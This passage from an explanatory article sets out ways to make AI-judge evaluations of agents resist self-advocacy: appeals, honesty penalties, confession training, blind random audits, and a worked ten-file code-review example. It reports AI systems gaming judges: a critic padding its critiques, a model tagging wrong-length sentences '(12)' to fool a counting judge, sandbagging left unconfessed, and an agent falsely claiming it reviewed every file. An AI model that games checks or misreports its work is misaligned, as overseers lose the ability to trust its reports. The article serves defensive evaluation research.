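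The critic was also an advocate, because it earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Such a limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a complicated error.

Some judges may find arguments too hard to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two advocates work through their disagreements together. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% for the weakest judge but worsened them by 2.8% and 3.7% for the stronger ones. Cooperating advocates could also agree on the same mistake, so an evaluator who wants protection from self-advocacy has more reason to use an independent critic.

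### Appeals

A candidate may point out a real mistake after the verdict, but confident replies with no new evidence raised most papers' review scores. The evaluator should therefore admit an appeal only if it contains new evidence that a judge can check, such as the order number of a refund. A claim like "the reviewer has underestimated this work" does not qualify.

A fresh judge should then look at the evidence without seeing the first verdict or the candidate's name. This avoids an argument with the judge who made the original decision and keeps the old score from anchoring the new one. The evaluator can share the first judge's factual findings, such as a list of files the agent opened, so the new judge doesn't repeat the work.

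A fresh judge also gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a run that should fail has a 10% chance of passing each time a different judge sees it. With three appeals, the chance that at least one of the four judges passes it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Allowing only one appeal reduces this problem. It is better to let the new judge change only the finding that the evidence concerns, so that an appeal about a refund doesn't reopen the rest of the score.

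This procedure is inferred from experiments on its parts. Its main drawback is that a candidate with a sound argument but no new evidence loses, even when the first judge misread the work. A human reviewer could hear a few of those cases.

### Making honesty pay

All these steps try to prevent a false claim from succeeding. A penalty can make it not worth trying. Let b be the amount by which an accepted false claim raises a candidate's score above what an honest report would earn, P the penalty if the judge catches it, and q the chance of being caught. Honesty pays when

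qP > (1 − q)b.

If an agent has left three of ten files unread and the judge checks one at random, q, the chance of finding an unread file, is 30%, so the penalty must be more than 2.3 times the benefit. Checking three files raises q to 71%, and a penalty of about 0.4 times the benefit is enough. With a complete log, software can check every file, and a small penalty is enough.

Large penalties also punish agents for honest mistakes and for errors in the log, and they may lead agents to make vague claims that nobody can disprove. The evaluator can prevent vague claims by requiring every report to state which files the agent did and did not read, and by counting any file it does not mention as unread. This argument is theoretical, and none of the experiments described here measured how agents respond to such penalties.

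OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tests a different incentive. A model gives its answer and then, in response to a separate prompt, writes a confession listing the instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and anything uncertain. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

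In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all its answers on average. If it misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, for example, it failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

The most informative experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge became less accurate as the model learned this trick. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

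*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is easier for a model than deceiving the judge. If a denial would fool the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average when the judge accepts it more than half the time. A model that cheated can usually show how it did so, so the judge only has to verify the fault instead of searching for it.

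This reasoning applies better to admissions than to denials. A model that reports no problems may have none or may be hiding one, and checking can be as hard as judging the original work. Most failures to confess occurred when the model was confused about what it had done, so confessions may not catch careless overclaiming. Training also appeared to make confessions worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it was trying to avoid a high score.

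Training one set of weights for both tasks could also affect the model's ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small add-on that stays off while the model does its main task.

If an evaluator ranking AI systems lowers a system's score because it confessed, the incentive to hide faults returns. Even if training keeps the two rewards separate, a developer who releases the highest-scoring version will tend to choose versions that confess less. The evaluator could instead use confessions to decide where to look, lower the score only for faults found in the work, and give separate credit for disclosure.

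### Auditing the cases that nobody questioned

Evaluators usually send people the cases that a judge flagged as suspicious. But successful self-advocacy leaves a case looking normal, so human reviewers may never see the judge's worst mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore propose that people also review a random sample of the cases the judge did not flag.

A high rate of agreement between people and the judge is not enough. In one constructed example, they agree on 90 of 100 medical notes, but the judge misses all five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones. An evaluator who reported only the 90% agreement would conceal this failure to catch unsafe notes.

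The reviewers should not know the judge's verdict. In a mammogram study cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, incorrect suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. For the same reason, the reviewers should not know which system did the work, and they should score the work before reading the system's report.

The main drawback is the human time required. If 2% of the runs a judge passed are failures, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. Reviewing those 100 runs at half an hour each would take 50 hours. A sample of 300 would almost certainly contain at least one failure, but would take 150 hours. A reviewer may also miss a failure in the sample, as the programmers who tested an agent's code often did. Abou Mrad and colleagues present their audit as a proposal whose benefits still need testing.

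### The ten-file review

Suppose our agent has opened seven of the ten files, reported six defects and written "I reviewed all ten files". Before the run, the evaluator had set three criteria: the agent should open every file, report real defects and disclose any gaps. The system that supplies the files logged each request, including requests from subagents, and the agent can't edit that log.

A judge from another model family receives the files and the list of defects under a code name. It confirms that five of the six defects are real and scores the quality of the findings. Software then counts seven files in the log, without input from the judge.

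The judge reads the report only now. By the standard of Smyth and colleagues, the report is an explicit overclaim, so it receives a penalty. If the agent had written "I did not open these three files", it would have received the same score for its findings and no penalty. If it had said nothing about coverage, comparing the log with the list of ten files would still have shown that it had not opened three of them.

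An independent critic, limited to 150 words, points to a serious defect in the ninth file, which the agent never opened. The judge opens the file and confirms the defect. A panel of five judges would add little here, because they would all read the same log. The evaluator might use a panel to rate how clearly the agent explained the defects, which is more a matter of opinion.

The agent then appeals. If it cites a subagent's log entry that the first count missed, a fresh judge can check it and correct the total to eight. If it says that the remaining files contained only boilerplate, the appeal fails, because the agent could not have known this without opening them. If the run had passed, it might have been selected for the random audit, where a person would have reviewed it without knowing the result.

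Most of the protection in this example comes from the log comparison, one of the easiest steps. But a list of opened files does not show how much of each file the agent read. The evaluator can count the lines read as well as the files opened, and can plant a few known defects before the run to see whether the agent finds them.
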